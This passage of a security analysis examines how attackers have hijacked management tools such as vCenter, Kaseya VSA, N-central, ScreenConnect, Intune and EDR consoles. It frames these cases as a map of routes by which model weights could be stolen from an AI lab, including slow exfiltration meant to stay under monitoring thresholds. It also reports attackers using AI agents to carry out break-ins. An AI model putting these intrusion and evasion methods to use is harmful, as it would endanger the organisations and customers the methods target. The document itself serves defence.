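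Organisations can block the relay by requiring signed connections, turning on similar protection for the database and blocking unnecessary connections to the SCCM servers, but someone has to know to make these changes. Once a software flaw has a CVE number and a fix, a vulnerability scanner can find unpatched servers, but a dangerous setting that the software permits may last as long as the installation does. SpecterOps notes that desktop or server administrators usually run SCCM, and that security teams may overlook it.

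The SCCM techniques usually require a foothold inside the organisation, such as an employee's account, whereas the Salt flaws worked for anyone who could connect to the master. The evidence for the SCCM techniques comes from penetration testers, and some of the techniques have only been tried in a laboratory. It shows that these control paths exist in real organisations but gives little indication of how often criminals or spies use them. The distinction between flaws and settings isn't absolute, since the Salt flaws did most of their damage where someone had left a master open to the internet.

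### The vCenter zero-day of 2026

In November 2026 it became clearer what spies do with a central management server. Organisations use VMware's vCenter server to manage their virtual machines and the physical servers that run them, which use VMware's ESXi software. On 19 November VMware's owner, Broadcom, fixed a flaw, CVE-2026-123890, that let anyone who could reach vCenter over the network become its administrator without a password. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-123890* (2026), part of the login process relied on values generated from the clock, which an attacker could predict and use to recover a session's secret key.

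Attackers had been using the flaw since at least early September, making it a zero-day (a flaw exploited before a fix exists). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits vSphere* (2026), written with Google's incident response company Mandiant, attributes the attacks to a group it calls Armory Castle and suspects of links to China. Ferris's *vCenter Zero-Day CVE-2026-123890 Patched After Exploitation* (2026) reports that Mandiant has evidence the group knew of the flaw before 29 July, almost four months before Broadcom's fix.

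Markovic (2026), in *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)*, describes one group's intrusion. The group got in through a different zero-day in BeyondTrust Remote Support, a product that lets support staff control computers remotely. It then moved to internal Linux appliances that had no EDR software and attacked vCenter from there. It gave itself an administrator account and copied vCenter's directory database, which contains the key that signs login tokens. The group also had a tool that uses this key to forge a token for any user, which vCenter accepts without asking for a second factor such as a code from a phone.

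From vCenter the group moved to an ESXi server and copied the Active Directory database from a Windows machine's virtual disk. It didn't need to log in to Windows, because whoever controls the physical server can read the disks of the virtual machines on it. Loder classed the virtualisation platform beneath a domain controller as tier 0 because of this danger. EDR software inside a virtual machine cannot easily detect someone reading its disk from the physical server. The group then moved the files to the BeyondTrust appliance, and Google believes the group sent them out from there.

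In *Chinese espionage group targets critical flaw in VMware vCenter*, Jones (2026) reports that, according to a Google analyst, investigators had confirmed a few victims and thought there were probably more. The intrusion has little in common with what happened at Ghost. The group used a zero-day against vCenter, went unnoticed for weeks or months, and stole credentials it could use elsewhere.

Other investigations suggest that this wasn't an isolated case. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) described break-ins at American law firms, software providers and technology companies in which spies used malware called BRICKSTORM to keep long-term access. Carrera (2026), in *vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware*, followed up that research with advice on defending vCenter and ESXi, which intruders were attacking directly to work beneath the virtual machines' operating systems. Both publications come from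 Mandiant, as does most of the evidence on Armory Castle, so they are not independent confirmation. Together they are still strong evidence that state-linked spies seek out central management servers.

No patch was available before 19 November, so faster patching could not have stopped the earlier attacks. Broadcom offered no workaround when it released the fix, although restricting network access to vCenter would have reduced the exposure. Version 7.0 still has no public fix, and the group's tool works on it. Even when a fix exists, there may be little time to apply it. In August 2026, attackers exploited a separate vCenter flaw five days after Broadcom disclosed it (Mascellino, 2026, *vCenter Flaw Exploited Just Five Days After Disclosure*).

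### Puppet's certificate key

Several recent flaws in Puppet differ widely in severity. One in Puppet Enterprise, the commercial edition, let users run operating system commands only if they already had high privileges. Cybersecurity Help's *Privilege escalation in Puppet Enterprise* lists no available exploit for it. Another, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) published in July 2026, could leave passwords unencrypted in a file on managed hosts. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no exploitation of this second flaw.

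Attackers have exploited a third flaw, CVE-2026-115731, in Puppet Server. The fix came out on 3 November 2026, and CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 17 November. Neodyme, the firm that found the flaw, warns that an attacker who can run code on the server can steal the private key of Puppet's certificate authority and pose as any other machine in the fleet (cited in Jack, 2026, *Patches don't revoke stolen signing keys*, an article for the security company Suriq). The attacker could then request another host's catalog, which may contain passwords. The attacker could also use the key to certify a fake Puppet server, but would still have to get agents to connect to it.

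A stolen key still works after the fix is installed, and so does the token-signing key taken from vCenter. When DigiCert's log key was suspected of being compromised, Chrome could stop trusting that log on behalf of every user. As Jack points out, no outside body can do the same for a certificate authority inside a company's own Puppet server. The company itself has to replace the key and the certificates that depend on it.

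## Remote monitoring platforms and the customers downstream

In most of the Salt, vCenter and Puppet cases, the server belonged to the same organisation as the machines it controlled. An RMM server often belongs to a managed service provider (MSP), and an attacker who takes it over can reach the machines of all the provider's customers. Those customers may never have seen the console and may not know which product their provider uses.

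### The Kaseya attack of July 2021

Customers of Kaseya's RMM platform, VSA, can run it on their own servers or use a copy that Kaseya hosts. In April 2021 the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer group that looks for flaws and reports them to vendors privately, told Kaseya about seven flaws in VSA. Kaseya fixed some of them that spring but was still working on the others when, on 2 July, criminals used one that let outsiders bypass the login (CVE-2021-30116).

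The criminals were affiliates of REvil, a group whose ransomware other gangs used. They struck on the Friday before the Independence Day weekend, when many American businesses were short-staffed. They bypassed the login on VSA servers reachable from the internet, uploaded a file and created a procedure, VSA's name for a job that runs on many machines. They disguised the procedure as a routine update to the VSA agent.

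Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021) describes what happened next on the customers' Windows computers. The agent received the job from its usual server and saved the file in its working folder. After a delay that varied between victims, about 90 minutes in the case Sophos describes, it tried to turn off Microsoft Defender's main protections, then decoded the file and ran it with full system privileges. The file installed an old but genuine copy of a Microsoft antivirus program and, next to it, a malicious library that the program loaded. The encryption therefore ran inside a program with a valid Microsoft signature, which security software usually trusts.

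The attackers also benefited from Kaseya's requirement that customers exclude its agent's folders from antivirus scanning. Kaseya required this because an RMM agent routinely writes new files and runs them, which antivirus software may block. The exclusion let the first stage of the attack through, although Sophos found that several antivirus products recognised the ransomware itself.

Sophos saw no sign that the attackers tried to copy data before encrypting it, and linked this to the scale of the attack. The criminals who mined cryptocurrency on Salt minions had probably made a similar choice.

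### How many victims there were

Published figures for the attack range from about 30 to more than a million because they count different things. Kaseya counted its own customers and then the businesses those customers served. Huntress, a security company that works mainly with MSPs, published an early count of the affected providers it knew about, and REvil counted devices.

| Unit | Figure | Who gave it |
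|---|---|---|
| Kaseya customers with breached VSA servers | Fewer than 60 | Kaseya |
| MSPs among them | About 30 in the first days | Huntress |
| Businesses downstream | Fewer than 1,500, and well over 1,000 | Kaseya and Huntress respectively |
| Devices | More than a million | REvil, without confirmation |

The first three figures are consistent. Some of Kaseya's customers used VSA only for their own machines, and Huntress didn't know of every provider, so a count of 30 MSPs is compatible with a total of nearly 60 breached customers. At the upper limits of these figures, each breached customer exposed an average of 25 businesses.

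REvil's figure of a million devices is harder to believe, because it would mean an average of about 670 at each of 1,500 businesses, and Kaseya described the victims as mostly small firms, such as dental practices and architects' offices. A few were much larger. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop wasn't a Kaseya customer, but it depended on a supplier that used VSA, and it closed most of its roughly 800 shops because its tills stopped working.

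The ransom demands also fit the smaller count. According to Sophos, REvil asked most victims for $45,000 each and offered a tool that would unlock everyone's files for $70 million. At $45,000 each, the demands on 1,500 businesses would total $67.5 million. This is weak evidence, since REvil may have chosen its price for other reasons.

The attackers could have hit many more servers. DIVD's scans found more than 2,200 VSA servers reachable from the internet around the time of the attack. Two days later, after Kaseya told customers to switch their servers off, fewer than 140 were still reachable.

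### The false update did not come from Kaseya

People often describe the attack as if Kaseya had sent its customers infected software, as SolarWinds did in 2020 after spies got into its build system. The phrase "supply chain attack" suggests this reading, as does the subtitle of Sophos's article, which refers to Kaseya's "update system".

The attackers sent the fake update from the VSA servers they had broken into. They signed the ransomware with a certificate in the name of PB03 Transport Ltd, which Sophos had seen only on REvil's malware. Kaseya found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its code, and said that all the breached customers ran VSA on their own servers. Kaseya had over 35,000 customers, and an attacker inside its build system could have sent the file to far more of them.

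Waiting a few weeks to install Kaseya's updates would not have protected customers, because the malicious update did not come from Kaseya. An MSP would have been much safer if its server had been closed to the internet, even with the flaw unfixed.

### N-central and the tunnels that outlasted eviction

Attackers used a similar route in 2026 through N-central, an RMM platform made by N-able. On 31 July, N-able's monitoring service detected an intruder in a customer's network exploiting an unknown flaw in N-central. The flaw, an authentication bypass (CVE-2026-18577), gave the intruder administrative control of the server without a password. *N-able N-central Flaw Sees Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that every earlier version was vulnerable. N-able rated the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10 rather than higher, partly because it considered the attack difficult to carry out.

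According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-18577* (2026), the flaw was discovered after an incomplete fix for an earlier bypass. N-able released a new fix on 2 August, then found a related way in and released another on 6 August.

Once inside, the intruders opened remote sessions on customers' machines with Take Control, N-central's remote access feature. On some of those machines they installed a tunnel service from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The service opens an outgoing connection to Cloudflare that the intruder can use to get back in. N-able's *N-central Security Update* (2026) explains that the service keeps working after the provider has removed the intruder from N-central, because it runs on the customer's machine. Sophos (2026) found that intruders also installed other companies' RMM tools as additional ways back in.

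Installing the fix therefore didn't end a break-in that had already begun. Intruders had also created new accounts and reset the passwords of existing ones. N-able told customers to assume they had been compromised if they had waited more than a few days to install the fix, even if its scanning tool found nothing.

Huntress' *Rapid Response* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the intruders' behaviour. They looked for important servers first, typically domain controllers, listed the programs running there and disconnected. They moved quickly through several machines in each network. Huntress doesn't say what they wanted, but they behaved more like people surveying a network for later use than like the REvil affiliates. Huntress adds that the N-central server often has no EDR software because it is a sealed appliance, which was also true of the machines from which Armory Castle attacked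 vCenter.

N-able said only that a "limited number" of customers were affected. Customers with servers hosted by N-able or a cloud company were mostly safe from new break-ins within a couple of days. By the afternoon of 3 August, almost all the cloud servers that Huntress could see had the fix, but 28.6% of the reachable self-hosted servers did not.

A month later, an attacker broke into a customer's N-central server even though it had every available fix. Huntress began investigating on 4 September. In *N-able issues patch for zero-day flaw* (Jones, 2026), Michael Tigges of Huntress said that a user who did not exist had created another account. Huntress found a way to do this with two new flaws, and N-able fixed both by 5 September. The next day N-able fixed a third flaw (CVE-2026-86218), which let an outsider run code on the server and had the maximum severity score of 10.

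Huntress could not establish which of these flaws the intruder had used, because the server had already overwritten its logs. N-able wrote in its release notes for the last fix that it had not confirmed any exploitation in customers' systems, but wrote on its incident page that attackers were using the flaw. It later reported "a handful of successful exploits" in another security update (2026). The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for exposed systems, counted nearly 1,500 N-central servers that anyone could reach, according to ThaiCERT's *N-able Releases Hotfix for Severe RCE Vulnerability in N-central*.

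### Thirty-three flaws published without notice

On the night of 8 November, researcher Sean Bales published 33 more alleged flaws in N-central, with code showing how to exploit them. Bales had combined some of them into four attacks that let an attacker run code on the server. One needed no credentials, and two gave root access. Bales had tested them on a version that N-able had not yet released and expected most to work on the current one.

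N-able took all its hosted N-central servers offline on Monday 9 November and told customers with their own servers to shut them down. It was still testing a fix that evening, according to Bailey's *N-able N-central Able2Shell* (2026). The shutdown left MSPs without their usual way of helping customers during an emergency.

The fix came out on 10 November and covered seven catalogued flaws. It also disabled N-central's remote control feature until a later update. Mascellino (2026), in *N-able Rushes Out N-central Fixes After 33 Zero-Days Go Public*, reports that attackers had tried the published code on decoy servers run by the security company WatchTowr before the fix came out. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Target N-central Zero-Days as N-able Rushes Patches*, adds that N-able dealt first with the flaws that need no login. That order was sensible, although an attacker who has stolen a technician's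 password can still use a flaw that needs a login.

By 13 November attackers were already exploiting another flaw that gave root access without a login, having started within hours of its publication (Arghire, 2026, *Hackers Exploit New N-central Zero-Day Hours After PoC Publication*). According to *N-able Ships N-central 2026.4 HF3 With 17 Flaw Fixes* (Reyes, 2026), N-able's next fix closed 17 flaws and removed some old programming interfaces. Providers also had to update the agents on their customers' machines.

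Bales and N-able disagree about whether publishing the 33 flaws helped. N-able (2026) complained that the flaws "were not responsibly disclosed". Bales confirmed to Mascellino that N-able had received no earlier warnings from Bales, and blamed an outdated note in the published files for some people's belief that N-able had ignored them. Bales argued that publication forces vendors to fix problems as fast as possible. John Pagliuca, N-able's chief executive, replied that publishing exploit code before customers can act "hands attackers a head start".

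Some evidence supports Bales. N-able produced a fix for the worst flaws in about two days, while Kaseya, which DIVD had notified privately, still had a dangerous flaw unpatched after almost three months. Attackers had also found N-central flaws on their own in August and September, so keeping quiet about a flaw doesn't guarantee that nobody is using it.

But publication in April 2021 would have given REvil's affiliates the Kaseya flaw three months earlier, and DIVD thought Kaseya had responded well. N-able had also shown in September that it could act fast on a private report, when it fixed two flaws within about a day of Huntress starting its investigation. A customer's recent break-in had given it an extra reason to hurry, but Bales never tested whether it would respond to a warning. A private report with a short, fixed deadline for publication would have kept most of the pressure on N-able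 without forcing its customers to protect themselves overnight before attackers struck.

The businesses downstream had the least control. They couldn't install the fix on their provider's server or decide when to shut that server down. At most, they could have stopped the N-central agent on their own machines, if they knew it was there.

### A blank key in a ScreenConnect extension

Two days after N-able's shutdown, an intruder attacked several MSPs that used ScreenConnect, ConnectWise's remote control product. Huntress' *SCKit Worm Installs Rogue ScreenConnect Clients and Session Cookie Relays* describes how the intruder installed their own copies of ScreenConnect on customers' machines through the MSPs' cloud-hosted consoles.

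Huntress traced the attack to RMM+, an extension from an independent developer that lets other tools control ScreenConnect sessions. Programs that use the extension authenticate with a shared key and need neither a ScreenConnect login nor a second factor. In two versions of RMM+, the key was blank by default, and the extension accepted a blank key until someone set one. Huntress found that most copies of the extension looked legitimate and were "usually added for a project and left in place" (quoted in Otto, 2026, *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say*).

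The intruder reached at least 288 computers in 48 organisations, about a third of them in the first 10 minutes and all within about 90 minutes. Huntress knew of at least six affected providers, according to Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*. That is an average of eight organisations per provider and six computers per organisation. The attack was much smaller than the one on Kaseya, but its speed is a problem for any provider, because an intruder who reaches nearly a hundred machines in 10 minutes may be finished with them before a technician has understood the first alert.

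On each computer, the intruder's software stopped the genuine ScreenConnect program and replaced it with the rogue copy. The copy reused the genuine program's code libraries, so the machine "still looks normal", in Huntress's words. A technician who expects to find ScreenConnect on a customer's laptop has little reason to check which server it connects to.

ConnectWise disabled five extensions in about 400 customers' systems. It said it had found no flaw in ScreenConnect itself and no breach of its own infrastructure, and Huntress also blamed the RMM+ extension. The distinction matters for deciding who has to fix what, but it mattered less to the providers, because the extension could do through ScreenConnect whatever an administrator could. Installing RMM+ added a way into the console without a second factor, even if the provider required one from every technician.

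### From a customer's machine back to the provider

In all these attacks the intruder went from the provider down to its customers, but an attack can also go from a customer up to the provider. In September 2026 ConnectWise fixed a flaw (CVE-2026-84869) in the program that technicians use to connect to customers' machines. Huntress' *CVE-2026-84869 in ScreenConnect Exploited to Run Malicious Files on MSP Technician Accounts* confirms that attackers then used it against MSP technicians.

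Attackers joined providers' ScreenConnect servers as guests, the role normally given to the person who needs help, and kept asking to run a file. When a technician with an outdated program joined the session, the file ran on the technician's computer. ThreatRoundup's *688,000 Requests and a 9-Second Takeover* (2026) reports Huntress's count of about 688,000 such requests to 42 providers' servers in four weeks. In one case, on 12 November, the attackers took about nine seconds to install a rogue copy of ScreenConnect on a technician's computer. Updating the server didn't help, because the flaw was in the technician's program.

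The software from the RMM+ attack could also steal a technician's login session and use it to reach the provider's other customers, but this had failed in every log Huntress checked.

Control normally runs from the provider to each customer, so one customer's infected laptop doesn't endanger another customer. But if an attacker can get from a customer's machine to the technician who services it, a control path connects any two customers, and each is exposed to the weakest security practices among the others.

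### Contractors and acquired companies

Even if an AI lab doesn't use an MSP, its contractors probably do. Suppose an engineering firm sends a contractor to help tune the lab's training servers, and the firm's MSP manages the contractor's laptop. Whoever controls the MSP's console controls the laptop, and can act as the contractor whenever the contractor is logged in to the lab. If the contractor has access to weight hosts, the console is part of a control path to the weights, even though it appears nowhere in the lab's inventory.

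The provider is unlikely to protect its console well enough, because it sets its security budget for its typical customer, perhaps an accountant's office, while the console becomes as sensitive as the most valuable thing any customer can reach. Spies know they can reach customers this way. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft attributed an October attack on ConnectWise itself to a group aligned with the Chinese government.

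A virtual desktop inside the lab protects less than it seems to, because someone who controls the contractor's laptop can see the screen and type into the session. The lab can allow virtual desktops for ordinary documents, in line with the exception Microsoft makes for partners' devices. For work on weight hosts, or on the tools that manage them, the contractor needs a computer that the lab supplies and manages.

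An acquisition brings the same problem on a larger scale. A start-up that a lab buys may have had a provider's agent on every laptop and server for years. If the lab connects those machines to its own network, or lets the new staff use them to reach model weights, it gives the provider a control path to the lab's most valuable assets. A firewall between the two networks won't remove that path, just as a firewall doesn't isolate hosts that share a Salt master.

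The lab can ask the start-up for a list of its remote tools, but it shouldn't rely on the list. RMM+ stayed on servers after the projects that needed it had ended. In the N-central attacks, the intruders left tunnels that didn't depend on N-central, so uninstalling the provider's agent would leave them in place. It is safer to wipe the acquired machines, reinstall them under the lab's own management without the old antivirus exclusions, and replace any passwords or keys that were stored on them. Until then, the new staff can use lab computers for anything that gives access to the weights.

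Sometimes the lab has to keep the provider for a while, for example because the start-up's product would stop working without the provider. The lab can then ask for a separate management server that only its own machines use and that nobody can reach from the open internet. This would have blocked the direct attacks on exposed Kaseya and N-central servers, and it keeps other customers' infected machines away from the server. The provider's technicians could still run code on the lab's machines, so if any of those machines give access to the weights, the technicians and their computers belong in the lab's tier zero.

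## Takeover with valid credentials and delegated access

An attacker can take over a management tool without exploiting a flaw in it, either by using a working administrator login or by controlling a provider that the victim has already authorised to run the tool. Two intrusions made public in 2026 followed these routes, one at the medical technology company Stryker and the other at an organisation that Microsoft did not name.

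### The Stryker attack of 11 March 2026

Stryker makes surgical equipment and implants and employs more than 53,000 people. On 11 March, staff in several countries found their work laptops and phones erased. In a letter dated 16 March, Stryker (2026) confirmed that the attacker had used the company's own device management service, Microsoft Intune, for the wipe, which disabled laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers. Intune lets administrators erase machines so that they can clear lost laptops and the phones of people who leave. In *The Stryker Attack*, Forrester considered it far more likely that the attackers had used such built-in functions than that Intune had a flaw.

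The letter doesn't explain how the attacker got in. An unnamed source familiar with the attack told BleepingComputer, in a report reposted by Fixed Intel, that the attacker compromised an administrator's account and created a new Global Administrator account before starting the wipe. Global Administrator is the most powerful role in Entra ID and includes full rights over Intune. A new account also keeps working if the victim resets the stolen account's password. Mishcon de Reya's *Stryker taken down by Iran-linked wiper attack* (2026) says the attackers put their logo on Stryker's Entra login page, which fits the BleepingComputer report because changing that page requires high-level directory rights.

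There are two theories about how the attackers got the first account. According to SecurityWeek's *Iranian Hackers Likely Used Malware-Stolen Credentials in Stryker Breach*, Alon Gal of the security company Hudson Rock found credentials for Stryker administrators in logs from infostealers, malware that collects saved passwords from infected computers. Gal said most were months or years old. The logs show that criminals had these passwords, but not that the passwords still worked or that this attacker used them. Notebookcheck points out that Stryker has not verified the theory. Piazza, Goldstrom and Elovitz (2026), in *Insights*, published the day after the attack, instead mention phishing, which reports had linked to the group's recent attacks in general.

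That group, Handala, presents itself as pro-Palestinian activists, but threat researchers consider it a front for Iran's intelligence ministry. It claimed responsibility immediately and gave much larger figures than anyone else.

| | Stryker | BleepingComputer | Handala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices erased | No number | Nearly 80,000, between 5:00 and 8:00 am UTC | More than 200,000 |
| Data stolen | No amount | Investigators found no sign of theft | 50 terabytes |

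The lower count is more plausible because it works out at about 1.5 devices per employee, while Handala's figure of 200,000 would mean nearly four. Handala may have included servers and virtual machines, but it also had a reason to exaggerate. Some later accounts, including Mishcon de Reya's, repeat its figure as fact. Even at the lower count, the attackers erased an average of about 440 devices a minute for three hours.

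The evidence against the data theft is thinner. Stryker hired Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident response team, and published the team's findings in a letter, *Stryker Corporation Partner and Customer Connections to the Stryker Environment* (2026). The letter reports no unauthorised activity after 11 March, but doesn't discuss whether anyone had copied Stryker's own files before then.

Stryker also corrected its early statements that the attack involved no malware. Its *Customer Updates* (2026) entry of 23 March said the attacker had used a malicious file to run commands that hid their activity, although the file could not spread. Stryker's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US financial regulator the same day, added that the disruption extended beyond the company's Microsoft systems. Unit 42 had also removed unauthorised means of regaining access. The attackers had therefore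 done more than log in and issue a wipe command, but none of these sources suggests that the malicious file erased the devices.

The attack disrupted orders, manufacturing and shipping. Some patients had operations postponed because implants made specifically for them arrived late. By 9 April Stryker's factories were fully operational again, according to MassDevice.

On 18 March CISA (2026) urged American organisations to secure their endpoint management systems and said it was working with the FBI to identify further threats. The alert confirmed that the attack had affected Stryker's Microsoft environment, and warned of similar activity that "misuses legitimate endpoint management software". It did not name Handala, count the devices or explain how the attacker had logged in. CISA made three main recommendations:

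- give each administrative role only the permissions it needs, over only the users and devices it needs;
- require login methods that phishing cannot defeat, and restrict access to privileged actions;
- require a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions, such as wiping devices, running scripts or changing roles.

Microsoft and Stryker contributed to the alert. Its recommendations refer to Intune, but CISA said the same principles apply to other endpoint management software.

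### The HPE Operations Agent intrusion

In May 2026 Microsoft described an attack that began with a compromised IT services provider. The provider managed the victim's servers through HPE Operations Manager, a console that monitors machines and runs scripts on them. Each managed server ran the HPE Operations Agent. The attackers gained control of the console and sent their own scripts through it. Microsoft emphasises that they exploited no flaw in HPE's software, but doesn't explain how they broke into the provider.

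The first scripts ran on several servers, including a domain controller, and mapped the network and its directory. Between days 9 and 14, the attackers used the same agent to install a component on that domain controller. Windows notifies this component whenever someone logs in, which gave the attackers users' passwords in plain text.

On days 54 and 55 the attackers added a malicious password filter to two domain controllers. Windows sends every new password to such filters so that an organisation can enforce its own rules, such as banning common words. Resetting a stolen password, the usual response, no longer helped because the attackers also received the new one.

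The attackers also prepared other ways back in. They placed web shells, pages that run an intruder's commands, on two internet-facing web servers. They ran ngrok, a tunnelling service similar to the Cloudflare one the N-central intruders used, on internal servers. They then used a stolen privileged account to log in to database servers and domain controllers.

Microsoft's incident responders joined on day 123, after the intrusion had already been detected. According to Microsoft's timeline, the attackers came back between days 104 and 106, "following initial detection", and used their remaining access to install more tools. The first response had evidently not removed all of their access.

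### Why ordinary detection missed it

Security software looks for signs such as unfamiliar programs, exploits and unusual behaviour. The HPE agent was signed and approved, and running scripts was one of its normal functions. An analyst who noticed a new script on a domain controller could have traced it to the agent and from there to the correct console. The analyst would then have had to ask the provider, which the attackers had compromised, to learn that nobody had legitimately ordered the script to run.

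The later steps were also hard to tell apart from normal work. The attackers logged in with valid passwords, and the tunnel made some of their connections appear to come from an internal database server. Because the two web servers had no EDR software, Microsoft could not establish how the first web shell got there, though it thinks the HPE agent very likely delivered it.

Microsoft traced the attack from a workstation that was contacting a known malicious domain back to the scripts and the provider's console. If the attackers had used a new domain, the investigators would not have had this clue.

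The attackers did use malicious files, including the password filter and the web shells. Microsoft now advises defenders to search for unsigned components like those installed on the domain controllers. Such a search could have found the attackers' components even if their delivery looked routine.

### Why a weight thief would prefer the quiet approach

Someone who wants to steal model weights needs the files intact and enough time to copy them. A mass wipe alerts the lab within hours and may destroy the files. The HPE intrusion is therefore a better guide to how a thief would reach the weight hosts and keep access.

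A longer stay also makes the copying harder to notice. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. Copying them in three hours, the length of the Stryker wipe, would require about 1.5 gigabits per second, which a lab that monitors its outgoing traffic should notice. Spread evenly over 123 days, the same copy would require about 1.5 megabits per second, roughly as much as a video call.

Microsoft's account of the HPE intrusion describes the theft of passwords but not of large files. Another attack shows how attackers might steal large files too. Microsoft (2026) reports that a group it calls Storm-2949 stole accounts at one organisation, probably by starting password resets and persuading staff to approve the resulting login prompts. Some of those accounts had broad rights in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The group used these accounts to change the access settings of a store of passwords and keys,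 and read dozens of secrets in four minutes. It then allowed connections to the organisation's storage accounts from the group's own internet addresses, obtained the keys to those storage accounts and downloaded large amounts of data over several days.

Storm-2949 also ran commands on virtual machines through Azure and installed ScreenConnect on several of them, but found little of value there. A lab that keeps its weights in cloud storage could lose them in the same way, without the thief running code on a weight host. The lab's map of control paths therefore has to include the cloud console and everyone who can change storage permissions there, as well as the tools that manage its servers.

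A quiet attack can also be fast. The group behind the October attack on ConnectWise used ARTEX, a framework in which AI agents carry out most of a break-in. Greig reports that Microsoft found several cases in which the group went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. A lab therefore can't assume it will have 123 days to notice an intruder.

The Stryker attack is a better guide to sabotage. A rival or hostile government could erase a lab's training servers to delay its work. A thief who already had a copy of the weights might do the same to destroy evidence.

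### Identity problem or tool problem

Gabe Knuth, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechSpective that the Stryker attack was "more of an identity management problem" that happened to involve Intune. Knuth argued that a company can manage its devices well and still lose them all if it doesn't protect access to the management console.

The use of valid credentials is a good explanation of how the attackers got into Stryker. If the press reports are right, Stryker could probably have stopped them by protecting one administrator's account better. Intune carried out commands from a valid administrator account, so Microsoft had nothing to patch. A Global Administrator may also have been able to do serious damage without Intune, for example by taking control of the company's Azure servers. Stryker's letter doesn't explain how Intune, which is made mainly for laptops and phones, could have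 disabled virtual servers, so some of the damage may have come from the account's other permissions.

The extent of the data loss also depended on what Intune could erase. Some employees had enrolled their personal phones in Intune and lost personal files in the wipe. Mishcon de Reya points out that Intune can also manage only the work apps on a phone, in which case it can't erase the whole device. With that setting, the attacker could not have used Intune to erase those employees' personal files, even with the stolen account. Other systems kept working because Intune didn't control them. For example, Stryker's Vocera Ease service used Entra ID for logins but ran on Amazon's cloud.

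The HPE intrusion fits Knuth's description less well. Microsoft's account does not suggest that the attackers needed a password from the victim to begin. They used the provider's management tool to install software on a domain controller, and that software gave them the victim's passwords. Better protection for the victim's accounts would have made the later logins harder but would not have stopped the provider's console from running scripts on the domain controller.

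The ConnectWise attack allows a comparison between valid credentials and delegated access because the group tried both. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group first tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations, failing more than 151,000 times without getting in. The group then turned to ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service, which many MSPs use to back up customers' Microsoft 365 data. The service had access to customers' files, Teams data and directories, according to *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users* (Jones, 2026).

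Customers had already approved the Cloud Backup application's access, so the attackers could use its stolen credentials to log in as the application. They reached more than 2,250 customer environments, although Microsoft didn't say how many they compromised. In some, the attackers' AI agents changed privileged roles and added new application credentials, which would let the attackers return later.

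The application's credentials also count as an identity in Microsoft's directory, but including them makes the identity explanation too broad to give customers much guidance. Giving every employee a hardware key would not have stopped an application that the customer had already approved. The customer could have limited the application's permissions or not connected it.

Storm-2949's failures also show that narrow permissions can stop attackers who have a valid identity. The group tried to add its own credentials to an application but lacked the rights. It later took over a virtual machine and tried to use the machine's identity to read stored secrets, but that identity did not have permission.

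Limits inside a tool only help if attackers can't remove them. If Stryker had required a second administrator to approve each wipe, an attacker with Global Administrator rights might have been able to create that second administrator. A lab therefore has to protect the accounts that control its tools as well as limit what the tools can do. Protecting only the accounts would leave the lab exposed to flaws like N-central's authentication bypass.

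## Endpoint security consoles and vendor update channels

An EDR console gives its users closer access to a machine than the Intune console misused at Stryker did, because analysts need to remotely inspect the individual files and running programs on a suspicious computer. The EDR vendor also has access, through the updates it sends to every agent.

### What an analyst can do from the console

Microsoft's EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, gives analysts a typical set of powers. They can collect evidence, run scripts and remove threats in its live response shell, according to Microsoft's *Investigate entities on devices using live response*. Basic commands list running processes, services, scheduled tasks and the like, but fetching a file, placing a file or running a script requires advanced rights. Outside the shell, analysts can press a button to isolate the machine from the network, restrict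 which programs it runs or collect a package of evidence.

Programs can use many of the same functions through Defender's API. D3 Security's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, a guide to connecting the product to other tools, lists separate permissions for live response, isolation and offboarding, which disconnects a machine from the service. Another permission covers indicators, the rules the agent uses to block or allow a particular file or address. An organisation can therefore let an automated tool isolate machines without letting it open a shell on them.

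Some of these powers would help an intruder read model weights, and others would mainly blind or disrupt the defenders.

| Power | Use to a weight thief | Use against the defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Open a shell or run a script | Can read weights from disk or memory | Can stop logging and other security software |
| Fetch a file | Can take weights in pieces, or a key that opens the place where they are stored | Little |
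| Place a file | Can bring in a tool for copying or tunnelling | Can bring in a tool that disables the agent |
| Isolate a host or restrict its programs | None | Can cut off other monitoring tools and halt training |
| Add an exclusion or an allow rule | None by itself | Hides the intruder's program from the agent |
| Remove the agent | None by itself | Ends the agent's records for that host |

Disk encryption does little against a remote shell, because the running machine has already unlocked the disk. Fetching a file can also expose model weights, even though they are usually too large for the console's file size limit. An engineer's laptop may contain a key to the cloud storage that holds them, and that key is small enough to fetch.

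Removing an agent is fairly conspicuous because the machine stops reporting. An exclusion is harder to notice, because the agent keeps running and the console still shows a healthy machine while the agent ignores whatever the intruder put in the excluded folder. Kaseya's customers had created such exclusions themselves, and REvil's affiliates exploited them.

An intruder who controls the console needs few other tools. *EvilEDR* (Alachkar, Gaastra and colleagues, 2025) showed that an EDR product's built-in response functions are enough to control a computer remotely.

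### Octo Tempest and the security team's accounts

The best-documented misuse of EDR consoles is by Octo Tempest, a group of native English speakers who extort companies, which other researchers call Scattered Spider or UNC3944. Microsoft reported in 2023 that the group's members often begin by phoning a company's help desk. The caller pretends to be an employee they have researched, imitates that person's speech, and asks for a new password and a new second factor. In some cases the group approved the request itself, from a manager's account it had already taken over.

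The group then targeted the accounts of security staff and used them to operate the victim's EDR and device management tools. With these tools, it allowed its own malicious programs to run, installed RMM software, and removed or weakened security products. It also stole message databases from the encrypted messaging app Signal and files containing credentials. To keep the security team from noticing, it set up rules in their mailboxes that deleted emails from security vendors, which could include warnings about changes to the product.

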